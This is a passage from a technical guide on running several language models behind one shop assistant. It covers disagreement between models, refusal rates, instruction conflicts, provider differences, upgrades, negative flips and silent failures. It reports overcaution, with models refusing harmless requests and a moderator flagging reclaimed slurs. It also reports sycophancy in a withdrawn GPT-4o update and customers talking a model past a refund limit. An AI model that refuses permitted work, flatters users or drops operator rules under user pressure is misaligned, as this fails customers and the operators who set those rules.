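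Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the same set of about 300,000 requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and the researchers used it to score all twelve answers. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

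These rates are weak evidence about ordinary customer questions, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement. Twelve models also form 66 pairs, so finding one pair that disagrees is easy. Still, the differences followed a pattern. Claude models more often favoured ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. On other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same company differed among themselves.

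The five OpenAI models in the study disagreed even though they had the same published specification. All five complied with it on 76.1 percent of a random sample of requests, but on only 17.9 percent of the requests where they disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the specification itself, which tells models to assume the best intentions but also to avoid helping with harm. When a request might be research or might be dangerous, there may be no answer that satisfies both principles.

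The result most relevant to the shop is how often the judges disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged the same 5,000 answers against the full OpenAI specification. Claude flagged 48.1 percent as problematic, Gemini 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Any two judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of answers, and agreement among all three scored 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. The judge o3 approved the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The researchers checked such disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights. No judge was stricter in every case, so a company could not correct for the differences by making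 one model generally more lenient.

### Default refusals and separate classifiers

Models also differ in what they refuse when the system prompt doesn't mention refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same system prompt, with instructions to be a helpful computational biology assistant and answer as completely as possible. The 141 test questions came in sets of three that described the same protein-design task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and one from a toxin or tightly controlled pathogen. The models' outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent.

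In biology, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere, and 99.8 percent of Anthropic's refusals had the same safety-policy code. Weidener and colleagues therefore think the refusals reflect the route to the model more than each model's own judgment. Biology is an extreme case because companies guard it closely, so the gap would be far smaller for a coffee-machine shop.

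*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, Claude Opus 5 wrote a refusal for 6.2 percent and Anthropic's classifier blocked a further 17.4 percent. A company that compared only the models' own replies would miss the classifier's blocks, which made up nearly three quarters of these refusals.

Two models from one company can also differ. The same study tested six models on 7,664 prompts, most of them benign. Refusals ranged from 790 to 1,990. The lowest count appears to belong to Claude Opus 5 and the highest to Claude Haiku 4.5, both from Anthropic. Larger models aren't always more permissive. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, larger models refused to write code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where the word has an ordinary technical meaning, while smaller ones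 treated the request as harmless.

Rewriting the system prompt may not make the models behave alike. Weidener and colleagues tried four other wordings on a subset of their questions. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the three models from other companies changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. If the shop softened its prompt because one model refused too much, the new wording might barely affect that model and make another far too permissive.

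### The shop's instructions against the customer's

A customer may ask for something the shop has forbidden, such as a comparison with a competitor's machine. Developers generally train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message, and the user's message over text that a tool returns, but some models follow this order much more closely than others.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on more than 2,300 such conflicts. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6 percent of conflicts with the user. They followed the user's instructions in 69.6 percent of conflicts with text from a tool. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent, and a model that did well in conflicts with users could still do poorly in conflicts with tool text. In conflicts with users, compliance was lowest for rules about which tools the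 model may call, such as a rule restricting the refund tool.

All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company that benefits when customers worry about such weaknesses. But independent work is consistent with their findings. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorted eight models into those that favoured the system prompt, those that favoured the user, and those unaffected by where an instruction appeared. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. A router that moves a conversation between two sizes of one model could therefore change how much weight the shop's rules get. The study tested only conflicts about format, wording and style, so it does not show how the same models would treat a refund limit.

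### Disagreement between moderators

If the shop uses its models to screen product reviews under a rule against hateful language, differences between the models can affect some groups of people more than others. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that older classifiers often disagreed about texts on which human readers were unanimous, and that they disagreed more about texts on some groups than on others.

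This problem persists in newer models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) gave models hateful sentences that were identical except for the group they targeted. Two models missed the sentences about women more often than those about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model similarly missed sentences about immigrants more often. Whether the shop removes an insult would then depend on both the group it targets and the model that checks it.

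Moderators can also be too strict with the people a rule is meant to protect. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every example as harmful. Neither general-purpose nor specialised models were consistently better, so the shop couldn't solve the problem by choosing one type.

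### Asking the same question twice

Suppose model A refuses 4 percent of the shop's requests and model B refuses 10 percent. Both refuse the same 3 percent.

| | B refuses | B answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| A answers | 7% | 89% | 96% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The models disagree on 1 + 7 = 8 percent of requests. If a and b are the two refusal rates and c is the share that both refuse, the disagreement is

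d = a + b − 2c

Now suppose the router sends each request to either model with equal chance, and a customer asks the same question twice. Half the time her two messages reach different models, so she gets opposite verdicts on 4 percent of all requests. If the router sends a share p of requests to model A, the figure is

2p(1 − p)d

With 90 percent going to A, this falls to about 1.4 percent. The calculation assumes that each model always gives the same verdict on the same request. Real models' verdicts vary, which would add contradictions even in a system with one model.

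Refusal rates alone do not show how often two models disagree. If model A refuses 4 percent of requests and model B refuses 10 percent, they could disagree on anywhere from 6 percent, if B refuses everything A does, to 14 percent, if they never refuse the same request. Two models that each refuse 5 percent could agree completely or disagree on 10 percent. Companies therefore need to compare the models' decisions request by request. In *RefusalBench*, Grok 4.20 was the best of the 19 models at separating the riskiest questions from the harmless ones, although it ranked only seventh by how much it refused.

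In the example, the shop refuses 7 percent of requests overall, but no single model refuses at that rate. For 8 percent of requests, the answer depends on which model the router picks, so the shop can't accurately tell customers its policy without naming the model. Two customers can ask the same question and get different answers for no reason the shop could defend.

Of the customers who are refused, 2 in 7 would get an answer if they sent the question again. Someone who kept trying would almost always reach the more permissive model eventually, so only the 3 percent of questions that both models refuse would stay unanswered. The honest customer who accepts the first refusal therefore faces a stricter policy than someone determined to get dangerous help.

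Session pinning prevents most contradictions within a conversation, but it prolongs differences in how customers are treated. One customer spends her whole conversation with a model that refuses 4 percent of requests, and another spends hers with a model that refuses 10 percent. The difference is worse if the router doesn't choose at random. If it sends short, simply worded messages to the small model and that model is stricter, customers who write simply will be refused more often.

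An outage can also break the pinning. tianpan.co's *The Provider Failover That Swapped Your Safety Policy Mid-Conversation* describes an invented but plausible case in which an assistant spends twelve turns discussing prescriptions for a controlled drug. The provider then fails, and a stricter model from another company refuses the next question. The engineers had planned the failover to keep the service running, and nobody responsible for safety had reviewed the second model's behaviour.

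### One model name, several providers

Even a single model can behave differently depending on which company runs it. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and any company can then run the model and sell access to it. These companies may use different software, settings and hidden instructions under the same model name.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K2, began publishing checks of other providers because the model's performance was "inconsistent across API vendors" (Moonshot AI, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025). In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes trying to pass the check with vLLM, a popular program for running models. On about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the same model on vLLM produced 218.

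Most of the failures came from formatting. The program silently dropped a setting that marks where the assistant's turn begins, so the model often continued the text instead of calling a tool. The program also inserted stray code into the history when an earlier message was empty, and rejected some correct calls because their labels had an unexpected form. After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

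The model still sometimes called a tool that appeared in the conversation history but was not included in the current request. This fault affects compliance with rules as well as quality. Moonshot's own service has a component that prevents such calls, but vLLM lacked one at the time. A shop that withholds the refund tool to keep a task read-only would need its own software to reject refund calls if its provider lacked that component.

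Moonshot AI says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it later found widespread differences between other providers' Kimi services and its own. It traced many poor scores to wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Its newer test first checks that a provider enforces the right settings, then tests image reading, long answers, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two large servers. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it gains if customers distrust its rivals.

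Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and has no such model to sell, compared providers with its own reference copy of each model and found mixed results. On one test of tool calling, some providers of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent, against 37 percent for the reference copy. Some providers of GLM-5.2 cut off answers so early that they scored half the reference result or less on hard science questions. But most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. The choice of software alone can also matter. *The Silent Hyperparameter* kept the weights, settings and hardware the same and found differences of up to 16.6 percentage points between programs for running models.

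A provider can also serve a different model altogether. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified models by their one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound". Each model gives some answers often and others rarely, so he looked for the model most likely to have given a particular set. With forty answers, this method identified the right model out of 94 candidates 92.5 percent of the time.

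He then tested 96 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. Of these, 92 matched the model they advertised. One service advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers that matched those of Google's Gemma 4. Two of three replies identified the model as Gemma 4, and the service billed exactly the number of tokens that Gemma would use. When OpenRouter chose the provider on the day of the audit, four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick had Gemma's token counts. The provider said it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. By 20 October 2026, OpenRouter no longer listed the service.

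Of the other three mismatches, one looked like the right model with its reasoning turned off, and Parikh could not resolve the remaining two. Outright substitution was therefore rare, but another 18 services were recognisably running the right model and answered differently from its other providers. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 of 15 services reasoned before almost every answer, three never did, and one did so 38 percent of the time.

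Hidden instructions affect policy most directly. Parikh found 19 services that billed more tokens for an identical message than other providers of the same model, which suggests that most had added text or used a different message format. Grok 4.7, reached through OpenRouter, billed 1,247 tokens for a one-line question that GPT-4o billed as 12. Outsiders can't read the added text or tell whether the developer or OpenRouter put it there. If it contains rules, the shop's system prompt is only part of the policy the model receives.

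*DiFR* (2025) notes that a measured difference between providers can come from degraded computation or from harmless choices, such as a different message format, so it does not prove poor service. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could distinguish services that declared different levels of numerical precision, which is often lowered to cut costs. But each service also came from a different provider, so precision may not have been the cause. These audits measured identity and accuracy, not refusals. To learn whether two providers apply its return rule the same way, the shop would have to send both the same return requests.

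### When models agree too much

If the shop makes all its models behave alike, they may be less useful for checking one another. Suppose 100 requests break a rule and the first model misses 10 of them. If a second model also misses one in ten, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will miss only one of those 10. If it tends to make the same mistakes, it might miss six.

Different models share many mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would coincide a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A company that pays for two leading models may therefore get less protection against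 errors than it expects, and when both models give the same wrong answer, their agreement can make it look correct.

One weakness that models share is in prioritising instructions. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) asked models to judge pairs of answers. When the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, the judges often preferred the answer that obeyed the user. On one group of these conflicts, most did significantly worse than random guessing. If a customer talks the small model into ignoring the refund limit, a second model that reviews the reply may also favour the customer's request over the limit and approve it.

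This is compatible with the wide disagreement Zhang and colleagues found, because most of their requests had no single right answer, while the study of shared mistakes used questions that did. Two models can disagree about whether travelling excuses a late return and still make the same mistake about the warranty.

Whether a difference between models harms or protects customers depends on how the shop uses them. When the router picks one model for each request, the difference makes the outcome a matter of luck. When both models judge every request, it can reveal a doubtful case. With the refusal rates from the earlier example, the shop has these choices:

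| Arrangement | Refused | Answered | Passed to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, chosen at random | 7% | 93% | None |
| Refuse if either model refuses | 11% | 89% | None |
| Refuse only if both refuse | 3% | 97% | None |
| Staff decide when the models disagree | 3% | 89% | 8% |

The last three arrangements cost more because every request goes to two models, but the verdict no longer depends on which model the router picks. Refusing when either model refuses works well for requests where a wrong approval could hurt someone, but it would work poorly for questions about descaler fumes, where customers need an answer and most refusals are mistakes. Staff review is the fairest option for contested returns, but at 10,000 requests a month, staff would have 800 cases to review.

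The shop can reduce that number by making its rules more precise. It could run both models on last year's late returns, read the cases on which they disagreed, and write down whether travelling counts as a good reason. Zhang and colleagues also recommend using disagreement to find unclear rules. Comparing the models can't expose a mistake that both make, so someone at the shop also needs to read a sample of the cases on which they agreed.

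## Upgrades that change the system's behaviour

Suppose the shop's assistant refused late returns in spring but accepts them in autumn. The return rule hasn't changed, but in September the shop replaced its small model with a newer version. The upgrade caused this policy drift, and it can also break unchanged parts of the system because the shop built them around the old model.

| Part | What the shop fitted to the old small model | What can happen after the upgrade |
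|---|---|---|
| Router | Predictions of which questions it answers correctly | Questions go to the large model although the small one could now answer them |
| Cascade | The confidence level below which the large model takes over | The large model takes over too rarely or too often |
| Prompts | Instructions that correct its habits, such as "keep replies short" | A model that is already brief turns curt |
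| Output checker | The exact format of its replies | The checker rejects correct answers |

Moslem and Kelleher call a router stale when the models in its pool have changed since it was trained. In the earlier routing example, the router estimated that the small model had a 70 percent chance of answering a warranty question correctly, and chose the large one. If the new small model answers 85 percent of such questions correctly, its score should rise from 0.695 to 0.845, above the large model's 0.80. The router still uses the old estimate, so the shop keeps paying 2 cents per answer for the large model, when its own rule, given the new accuracy, would choose the small one at 0.1 cents.

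Like routers that work by topic, ICL-Router can add a new model without retraining. It builds a profile from the model's results on a small set of questions. When a provider updates the model, the operator has to run those questions again, but may not know to do so if the model's name hasn't changed.

### A better small model that makes the system worse

Suppose the shop's cascade calls the large model whenever the small one's confidence is below 0.7. With the old small model, the cascade called the large model for 30 percent of requests. The new version is more confident, so the cascade now does this for only 12 percent, even though the code hasn't changed.

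That would be welcome if the new model's accuracy had risen as much as its confidence. In this invented example, it hasn't:

| Requests | Number | Answered before the upgrade by | Answered afterwards by | Wrong before | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions are confident | 700 | Old small model, 92% right | New small model, 94% right | 56 | 42 |
| Only the new version is confident | 180 | Large model, 90% right | New small model, 60% right | 18 | 72 |
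| Neither version is confident | 120 | Large model, 80% right | Large model, 80% right | 24 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 98 | 138 |

If the old small model would have answered only half of the 180 requests correctly, the new one is better on everything it now answers. Yet the whole system's share of correct answers falls from 90.2 to 86.2 percent. Costs also fall because the large model is used less, so a shop that tracks its costs may think the upgrade went well.

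Raising the threshold until 300 requests reach the large model again would cut the wrong answers to 84, provided they are the same 300 as before. But if the new small model got 95 percent of the 180 requests right, sending them to the large model would waste money and make the answers slightly worse. The shop therefore has to grade a sample of the new model's answers at each level of confidence and use the results to set a new threshold.

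### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the shop tests both versions on 1,000 stored cases.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 790 | 60 | 850 |
| Old version fails | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The new version passes 3 percentage points more cases, but 60 of the old version's passes have become failures, a negative-flip rate of 6 percent of all cases. The shop could not have worked this out from the two totals alone, because 850 and 880 passes are compatible with anything from 0 to 120 negative flips. Published rates use different denominators. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count only the cases that the old version passed, which here would give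 60 out of 850, or 7.1 percent.

Going back to the old version would repair those 60 cases and break 90 others. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports a large difference of this kind for models that judge whether a search result is relevant. With one prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced a regression rate of 6.7 percent, but going back lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's correct judgments. Upgrading Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 produced a regression rate of 4.8 percent with a simple prompt and 11.5 percent with one based on a rubric. If the shop uses a model to check replies, the wording of the checking rules may therefore affect how many verdicts change with the next version.

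A negative flip in one component doesn't always reach the customer. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced an older keyword search with each of three newer retrievers, the components that find passages for a model to read, and examined questions for which only the old search had found a relevant passage. On one dataset, the final answer went from right to wrong for 15 to 21 percent of these questions. For most of the rest, the model had already been answering incorrectly with the old passages. An improvement in one part can also harm the whole, as in the cascade example, so the shop needs to test the complete system as well as the part it has replaced.

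### From ChatGPT in 2023 to the withdrawn GPT-4o update

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent. The share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52 to 10 percent.

Critics, among them the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the study confused a change in behaviour with a loss of ability. The first version of the study tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, so when the model went from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "composite", it appeared to have become worse at arithmetic. Many of the programs that the June version wrote failed only because it had put formatting marks around them. The objection undermines the claim that GPT-4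 had become less capable, but software that ran its programs directly would still have stopped working.

In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple tried to prevent negative flips by training an adapter, a small addition to the new model, to preserve what the old version got right. The adapter reduced negative flips by up to 40 percent in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. A company that rents a closed model cannot train such an adapter and depends on the provider to do something similar.

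On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name, and the model became noticeably more flattering and more likely to agree with users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before release. In the shop, a model that changed this way might accept any excuse for a late return while still answering every question about parcels and warranties correctly.

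### Fifty answers to every question

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a negative flip, where the old version passes a case and the new one fails it, may be due to chance. If two versions each pass a case 80 percent of the time, a single run of each will show a negative flip 16 percent of the time even though the pass rate hasn't changed.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points between versions and the difference was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the version labels, the same procedure almost never found a change.

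| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
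| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

On every test, each upgrade improved the models' answers to some questions and worsened their answers to others. The shares of questions affected are probably higher than a company would see, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Several popular benchmarks had too few questions with mixed results to be useful.

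A single run would have been a poor guide to which questions had regressed. Xu and Wu drew one answer per question and version at random from their data and found 175 apparent regressions. Only 87 were on questions where performance had reliably worsened, and 8 were on questions where it had reliably improved. The single run also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions.

Almost all of the drop in instruction-following came from formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring ignored small differences in layout. A person reading the replies might not notice a change, but an output checker written for GPT-5.5 would start rejecting them. As with the GPT-4 programs of 2023, it may be fairer to call this a change in format than a loss of ability, but the shop's software would fail either way.

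On the same test, the upgrade to Sol also raised the average number of tokens per request by 36 percent, but the median by only 13 percent, because the longest requests grew most. Xu and Wu cite a public statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that his team had focused on average and median use before Sol's launch and missed cases of much heavier use.

The results also show why updating a stale router takes more than a new average score. Between GPT-5.4 and Sol, the average score for specialist knowledge rose by 3.8 points, but the gain was 8.4 points on questions that the benchmark labels easy, 2.7 on those of medium difficulty and 0.1 on hard ones. A router that added 3.8 points to all its estimates would underestimate Sol on easy questions and overestimate it on hard ones.

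### Sending risky requests back to the old model

While the old version is still available, the shop could keep both and use the old one for requests that the new one is likely to get wrong, but those requests are hard to recognise. Sheng and Lu tested this on pairs of open models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).

On multiple-choice questions that the old version had answered correctly, the new version was less confident on a negative flip than on an unaffected question 82 to 85 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. But in production nobody knows which questions the old version would have answered correctly. Without that information, the figure fell to between 59 and 63 percent, so the confidence threshold in the shop's cascade would be a weak guard against negative flips.

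For programming and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same answer often helped more. Companies that sell closed models through an API generally do not reveal enough of those probabilities for this comparison.

Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old version. In one case this caught 40 percent of the negative flips, but the old version also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Only one of the three cases they single out showed a clear net gain, which was three more problems solved out of 164 (1.8 percentage points) on a programming test.

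### A nearly drop-in upgrade with breaking changes

In September 2026 Anthropic described the move from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 as "mostly drop-in". The limits, price per token and the way the model divides text into tokens stayed the same, but the company's migration guide lists three changes that can break existing software and three in the model's behaviour.

| Change in Fable 5.1 | Possible effect in the shop | Does the API report an error? |
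|---|---|---|
| Developers can't force the model to call a tool | Requests that force an order lookup fail | Yes |
| Older models can't read its reasoning | A fallback model has to plan again | No |
| Edits to earlier messages invalidate its reasoning | Requests fail if the shop rewrites its system prompt during a conversation | Depends on the account and settings |
| It may call one tool at a time in long tasks | Looking up six orders takes six steps instead of one | No |
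| It writes fewer progress messages | The customer waits without seeing any news | No |
| It searches less often at the lowest effort setting | It answers a warranty question from memory | No |

The ban on forced tool calls is the easiest of these changes to discover, since the first such request fails. Anthropic advises developers to name the tool in an instruction instead and let the model decide whether to call it. A strict setting guarantees that any call has the right format, but not that the model makes the call. If the shop had relied on a forced lookup to check every customer's earlier refunds, the API would no longer enforce that check after the upgrade, and the shop would need to build it into its own refund tool.

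The drop in searches is harder to notice because a reply from memory arrives faster, costs less, and may be correct until the shop changes its warranty. Anthropic recommends raising the effort setting or telling the model when to search. More generally, it advises developers to retest the effort levels rather than reuse one they tuned for Fable 5.

Even developers who test carefully can also miss errors caused by Anthropic's check for edited messages. On Fable 5.1, Anthropic enforces the check by default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026. A firm whose software runs on its customers' own accounts might test on an older account, see no error, and then hear from new customers that the software doesn't work.

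### The same setting, a different fallback model

The shop can get a new model without upgrading anything. When Fable 5 launched, flagged biology requests fell back to Opus 4.8, but later in the year they went to Opus 5. So a user of Anthropic's apps who asked the same flagged biology question a few months apart could get answers from two different fallback models without changing a setting.

When developers let Anthropic choose the fallback model, the company can change it on its servers without any change to the developers' code. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted fallbacks for Fable 5, but the list doesn't identify the current default, so developers have to check the responses to find it.

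A shop that has tested its return rule on Opus 4.8 can name that model instead. It then keeps the behaviour it tested, but it won't get a better fallback until somebody edits the list. A named fallback can also limit upgrades elsewhere, because the API normally rejects a request if any model on the list lacks a feature the request uses.

Sonnet 5.5 has a reasoning setting that its fallback, Sonnet 5, does not accept. Under the June 2026 version of the fallback feature, the API rejects a request that uses this setting unless the developer specifies a separate one for Sonnet 5. Under the July version, the API accepts the request without a separate setting but turns Sonnet 5's reasoning off. The developer no longer gets an error, but a customer whose request falls back gets an answer written without reasoning.

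### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Pinning a version means requesting one exact release of a model instead of whichever release the provider currently recommends. This gives the shop time to test a new model, reset its thresholds and retrain its router before customers start using that model. The time is limited because providers retire old models on published schedules, and anyone who hasn't switched by the retirement date loses access.

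Delaying an upgrade doesn't necessarily make it harder. On the mathematics test, Xu and Wu found that performance got reliably worse on 6 percent of questions from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and on 15 percent from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but on only 5 percent in a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol. Performance on some questions fell in one step and rose in the other. On instruction following, the direct move made performance worse on 13.3 percent of questions, the same share as the second step alone. These results cover only two steps in one series of models, so they are weak evidence for a policy of skipping versions.

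A pinned model also keeps its faults. If the provider trains a later version to resist a trick that gets refunds out of the old one, a shop that has pinned the old version remains exposed. Pinning doesn't protect the shop from problems outside the model either, such as stricter filters or faults in the provider's servers. Anthropic, for example, adjusted Fable 5's classifiers in July and August 2026.

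In a multi-model system, pinning only some of the parts creates combinations that nobody has tested. A small model, a large model, a fallback model, a router and a safety classifier, each in an old or a new version, can form 2⁵ = 32 different systems. The shop can avoid most of them by pinning every part it controls and changing one at a time.

Pinning is the better default for a team that has the resources to run the tests, as long as it schedules its upgrade well before the pinned version's retirement date and upgrades sooner if a new version fixes a serious security flaw. A team that would never run the tests gains little from waiting and misses the fixes in newer versions.

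### Sudden changes on a release date

An upgrade usually shows up as a measure that jumps on one day and stays at its new level. In the invented cascade, the share of requests that reach the large model falls from 30 to 12 percent. At 1,000 requests a day, chance would rarely move that share by more than 3 points, so an engineer could see the change on the first day. The output checker's rejection rate and the length of the longest replies can jump in the same way. Vinay also recommends tracking the format of outputs and how much they vary. If the provider introduces the new version gradually, the measure moves to its new level over several days.

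A slope can also come from a change in the requests rather than in the models. Vinay calls this "data drift", and an example is Christmas shoppers beginning to ask about gift receipts. Rerunning a fixed set of old requests distinguishes the two causes, because those requests have not changed.

An upgrade can cause negative flips without worsening any average. In the example with 1,000 cases, the upgrade raises the pass rate by 3 points but breaks 60 cases. When this happens, complaints that a familiar task has stopped working are a better sign of the problem than the shop's overall scores.

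How to interpret routing shares after an upgrade depends on how the system chooses a model. In a cascade, the shares change as soon as the small model is upgraded, because the choice depends on that model's confidence. A router that uses only the question will keep sending the same requests to the same models, however much those models have changed. If the shop has just installed a much better small model and its router's shares haven't changed at all, the router is probably out of date.

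## Finding and containing failures that raise no error

Suppose the shop's engineer has a dashboard that shows uptime, error rate and response time. If a fault starts sending warranty questions to the small model, every request still returns a success code. The response time may even improve, because the small model answers faster.

Those measures show whether a reply arrived, but a language model writes a fluent reply even when it is the wrong model or lacks the full history. In the opinion article *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, which has no data of its own, Vardhan (2026) argues that tests before release rarely reveal wrong routing between model versions. He recommends setting targets for the quality of the whole system's answers, as companies already do for uptime.

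### Loud and silent failures

*FailureAtlas*, by Pandey and Singh, classifies failures by where they start and whether ordinary monitoring detects them. Loud failures produce an error code, a crash or a rejected request, while silent failures return a normal success code and set off no alarm.

| Layer | Loud entries | Silent entries |
|---|---|---|
| Network and transport | One slow operation freezes the whole gateway | None |
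| Streaming and protocol | None | Separate tool calls merge |
| State and session | None | Conversation turns overwrite each other |
| Model behaviour | None | None |
| Governance and cost | A counter of active requests never goes down; synchronised retries overload a provider | None |

The overwriting is a race, a fault that depends on which of two processes finishes first. Both processes read the conversation history, add a message and wait for the model to answer. The one that finishes last saves its copy over the other's, and the other's message is lost. If the customer sent two messages in quick succession, her request about the old address could be lost this way. Pandey and Singh found the race in their own test software, which ran against a simulated provider. They noticed it only because the models' scores for keeping a consistent persona fell unexpectedly.

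The merged tool calls come from a bug report about the gateway LiteLLM. When a model calls two tools at once, it streams the calls in numbered pieces so the application can tell which piece belongs to which call. The gateway restarted its count with every piece, so they all arrived as number 0. The application joined the arguments of both calls into one invalid text and saved it in the history. The error appeared only on the next turn, and it looked like a network problem. LiteLLM has since fixed the bug.

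Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures are silent, but only two of their five entries are silent failures. They argue that silent failures rarely reach bug trackers because nobody notices them, which is plausible but can't be tested with a catalogue built largely from bug trackers. They found many complaints that a model had got worse, but none specific enough to include. The catalogue also gives two different causes for the frozen gateway and links them to two bug reports. Pandey and Singh, who work for the gateway company Metriqual, acknowledge that relying on their own tests may have biased the selection. *FailureAtlas* is therefore more useful for naming failures than for estimating how often each one occurs.

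### From symptom to test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of question always gets a poor answer | The router sends it to a model that is too weak | Run a sample through every model in the pool |
| Costs rise but quality doesn't | The router overuses the most expensive model | Compare it with random routing at the same cost |
| Complaints contradict each other and cluster by hour or platform | An outage or a load-balancing fault | Send the same questions to each type of server |
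| A reply is empty but has a success code | A safety classifier stopped the model and no fallback ran | Count replies by the reason the model stopped |
| Answers on one subject are unusually weak | A classifier sends that subject to a fallback model | Compare the requested model with the one that answered |
| The assistant asks for the order number again | Software cut or summarised the history | Compare input tokens before and after the switch |
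| A reply contains another customer's details | Conversations share one store | Run 100 conversations at once, each with its own code word |
| A format error follows two simultaneous tool calls | The gateway merged the calls | Read the numbers on the raw pieces |
| Every refund is valid but their total exceeds the limit | Each delegated model received the whole limit | Add up refunds by customer |
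| Tone or layout changes during a conversation | Another model took over | Look up which model wrote each turn |
| Two identical cases get opposite decisions on the same day | Models or providers apply the rule differently | Send the case to each of them several times |
| Decisions differ from those of last spring | An upgrade changed how the system applies the rule | Run stored cases on the old and new versions |
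| A familiar task breaks while average scores rise | A negative flip | Compare the versions case by case, with repeated runs |

### Logging the model behind every turn

Most of these tests depend on a log. For each reply, the shop should store the model the router chose, the model and provider that answered, the prompt version, the reason for any switch, and the type of server if the provider reveals it. Khraishi and colleagues likewise recommend recording which model wrote each turn. The engineer can then list every turn whose model differs from the previous turn's and read those replies first.

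A model's name does not always identify the system behind it. OpenAI's older API returns a code, "system_fingerprint", for the configuration that served a request, and OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports 69,600 of these codes, collected over two months by sending one fixed prompt to six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. Even for pinned versions, no single code accounted for more than 19 percent of replies.

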